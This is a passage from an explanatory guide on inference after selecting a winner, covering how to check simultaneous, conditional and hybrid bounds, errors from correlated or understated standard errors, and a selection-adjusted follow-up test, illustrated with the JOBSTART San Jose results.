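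A reader can work out how many options the analyst corrected for from a reported 95% lower limit. The critical value c is the estimate minus the lower limit, divided by the standard error, and the implied count is log 0.95 / log Φ(c). San Jose's simultaneous limit of $2,571 gives a c of 2.66 and a count of 13, which matches the number of sites. A c of 1.645 means the analyst made no correction. The count should match the number of options in the experiment's records, and oddly specific settings in the winner suggest that there were other options.

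A bound can also fail if the choice changes after the correction. Suppose a firm runs five separate trials, computes a valid conditional limit for each trial's winner, and launches the product with the highest limit. If the five winners are equally good, the limit for that product is too high 23% of the time. Readers can suspect this error if the chosen option doesn't have the highest original estimate, or if the analyst ranked options by their corrected figures. The simultaneous bound remains valid when the choice changes, but its count of options must include those in all five trials.

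Some methods need the correlations between errors, and analysts sometimes assume that there are none. With two equally good options whose errors have a correlation of −0.5, a conditional 95% lower limit that assumes independence is too high about 8% of the time. If the correlation is +0.5, the limit is too high only about 2% of the time, so it is safe but looser than necessary. The sign of this mistake is a conditional or hybrid bound published with standard errors but no correlations, although the options shared a control group or a set of test cases. Analysts can also assume a correlation that doesn't exist. The simultaneous critical value for ten treatments that share a control group is 2.45, and using it for ten treatments with separate control groups lowers coverage to 93%.

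Standard errors that are too small reduce coverage more after a correction than before it. If they are 20% too small, the ordinary bound for a single option covers the truth 91% of the time. The simultaneous bound for 13 equally good options covers it only 80% of the time, because it relies on the far tail of the distribution.

To check standard errors, a reader can multiply each one by the square root of its sample size. If individual outcomes vary about equally across options, the products should be similar. In the JOBSTART table, 12 of the 13 products lie between about 17,900 and 22,800, but the one for Corpus Christi is 15,300. Its standard error of $971 looks too small, and the average product at the other sites implies about $1,250. Corpus Christi was the reference site in MDRC's regression, and the discrepancy arises because Andrews and colleagues used a different formula to reconstruct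 its standard error. This hardly affects the bounds for San Jose, whose closest rival was Atlanta.

A conditional interval can be valid even if it is absurdly long, with a lower limit dozens of standard errors below the estimate or at an impossible value, such as a negative donation. In a near tie, the distance from the estimate down to the lower limit should be about 3 divided by the lead, with both measured in standard errors. A very different figure suggests a programming error, often computing a tail probability as 1 − Φ(x), which a computer rounds to zero beyond about 8 standard errors. The analyst should publish the long interval rather than replace it after seeing it, and can commit to the hybrid method before the next study.

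### Testing whether selection explains a disappointing follow-up

When a winner does badly in a second study, either its first estimate was lucky or something has changed. Andrews and colleagues test the first explanation by asking how large a drop could result from selection alone.

Let F be the follow-up estimate, σ_F its standard error, and D = Xₖ − F the drop. If the true effect is the same in both studies, D would average zero without selection, and its variance would be σₖ² + σ_F². Selection matters because option k had to beat the runner-up's estimate u. Let

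w = σₖ² / (σₖ² + σ_F²)

which is the share of the variance of D that comes from the first study. The part of Xₖ that is unrelated to D is Xₖ − wD. With independent errors, holding that part and u fixed, option k wins only if D is above

cut-off = observed drop − (Xₖ − u)/w

The test therefore compares the observed drop with a mean-zero normal distribution truncated below at that point.

For the 12 replication sites of JOBSTART, the drop was 6,547 + 1,135 = $7,682, with a standard error of $1,992. The lead over Atlanta was $4,454 and w is 0.564, so the cut-off is about −$210. Before selection, the probability of a drop of at least $7,682 is about 1 in 17,000, and the probability of a drop above −$210 is 54%. Dividing the first by the second gives about 1 in 9,400, and doubling that for a two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.0002. Selection roughly doubles the p-value, which is far too small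 an increase to explain the result.

The forecast interval contains every follow-up result that this test would not reject at the 5% level. The cut-off depends on the drop, so the analyst must recompute it for each candidate result. The hybrid version also requires the drop to lie within a simultaneous range around zero, and adjusts the error level in the same way as the hybrid interval.

| Replication sites | Hybrid 95% forecast | Actual estimate | p-value | Increase in JOBSTART standard errors that would reverse the result |
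|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | $2,531 to $10,529 | −$1,135 | 0.0002 | 1.82 times |
| Four with the full model | $520 to $12,556 | −$1,556 | 0.007 | 1.72 times |

The last column matters because Andrews and colleagues had to reconstruct the standard errors. They started from a regression for a single year's earnings and made several assumptions to convert its standard errors. One is that participants' characteristics are unrelated to the site, but in the published data the ratio of men to women varied between sites by more than chance would explain. Another is that a person's unexplained earnings in the third year are unrelated to those in the fourth, which is also doubtful because someone who does unusually well one year often does so the next. But even a perfect correlation between the two years would raise the standard errors by a factor of only √2, or 1.41, which is less than the 1.72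 needed. For the replication, Andrews and colleagues did assume a perfect correlation, so its standard error is at the cautious end.

The selection correction makes this test more cautious than an ordinary one. If the analyst ignored selection, the JOBSTART standard errors would have to be about 2.5 times larger to reverse the result for all 12 sites. Larger standard errors make luck a better explanation for San Jose's win.

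In a near tie, the same test can miss even a large drop in effectiveness. The best fundraising letter led by one cent, with a standard error of about 35 cents. The conditional forecast for a second mailing of the same size would include zero, so even a mailing that raised nothing wouldn't show that the letter had become less effective.

A rejection also doesn't identify the cause. For San Jose, Andrews and colleagues think features that the new sites couldn't copy, such as close connections with local employers, may have mattered.

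### What to publish with a bound

A reader can recompute a bound only with the right inputs, and these depend on the method.

| Bound | Inputs, besides the winner's estimate and standard error |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Number of options tried, and their correlations or a statement that the analyst used a union bound |
| Conditional | The selection rule, and with independent errors the runner-up's estimate |
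| Hybrid | The inputs for the conditional and simultaneous bounds, and β |
| Locally simultaneous or zoom | All the estimates and standard errors, and for the locally simultaneous bound ν |
| Sample splitting | The size of each part and the random seed |
| Randomised choice | All the estimates, the amount and type of noise, and the random seed |

If the errors are correlated, the conditional and hybrid bounds also need every rival's estimate and its covariance with the winner's.

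For every bound, the analyst should state the confidence level, whether the bound is one-sided or two-sided, and whether its coverage is conditional. The analyst should also name the quantity being bounded, because a bound on the best option's value can look the same as a bound on the chosen option's value. It helps to list the options dropped along the way, the date the selection rule was fixed, and any condition the result had to meet to be published.

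The simplest way to meet most of these requirements is to publish a table of every option's estimate and standard error, with the covariances if the options share data.
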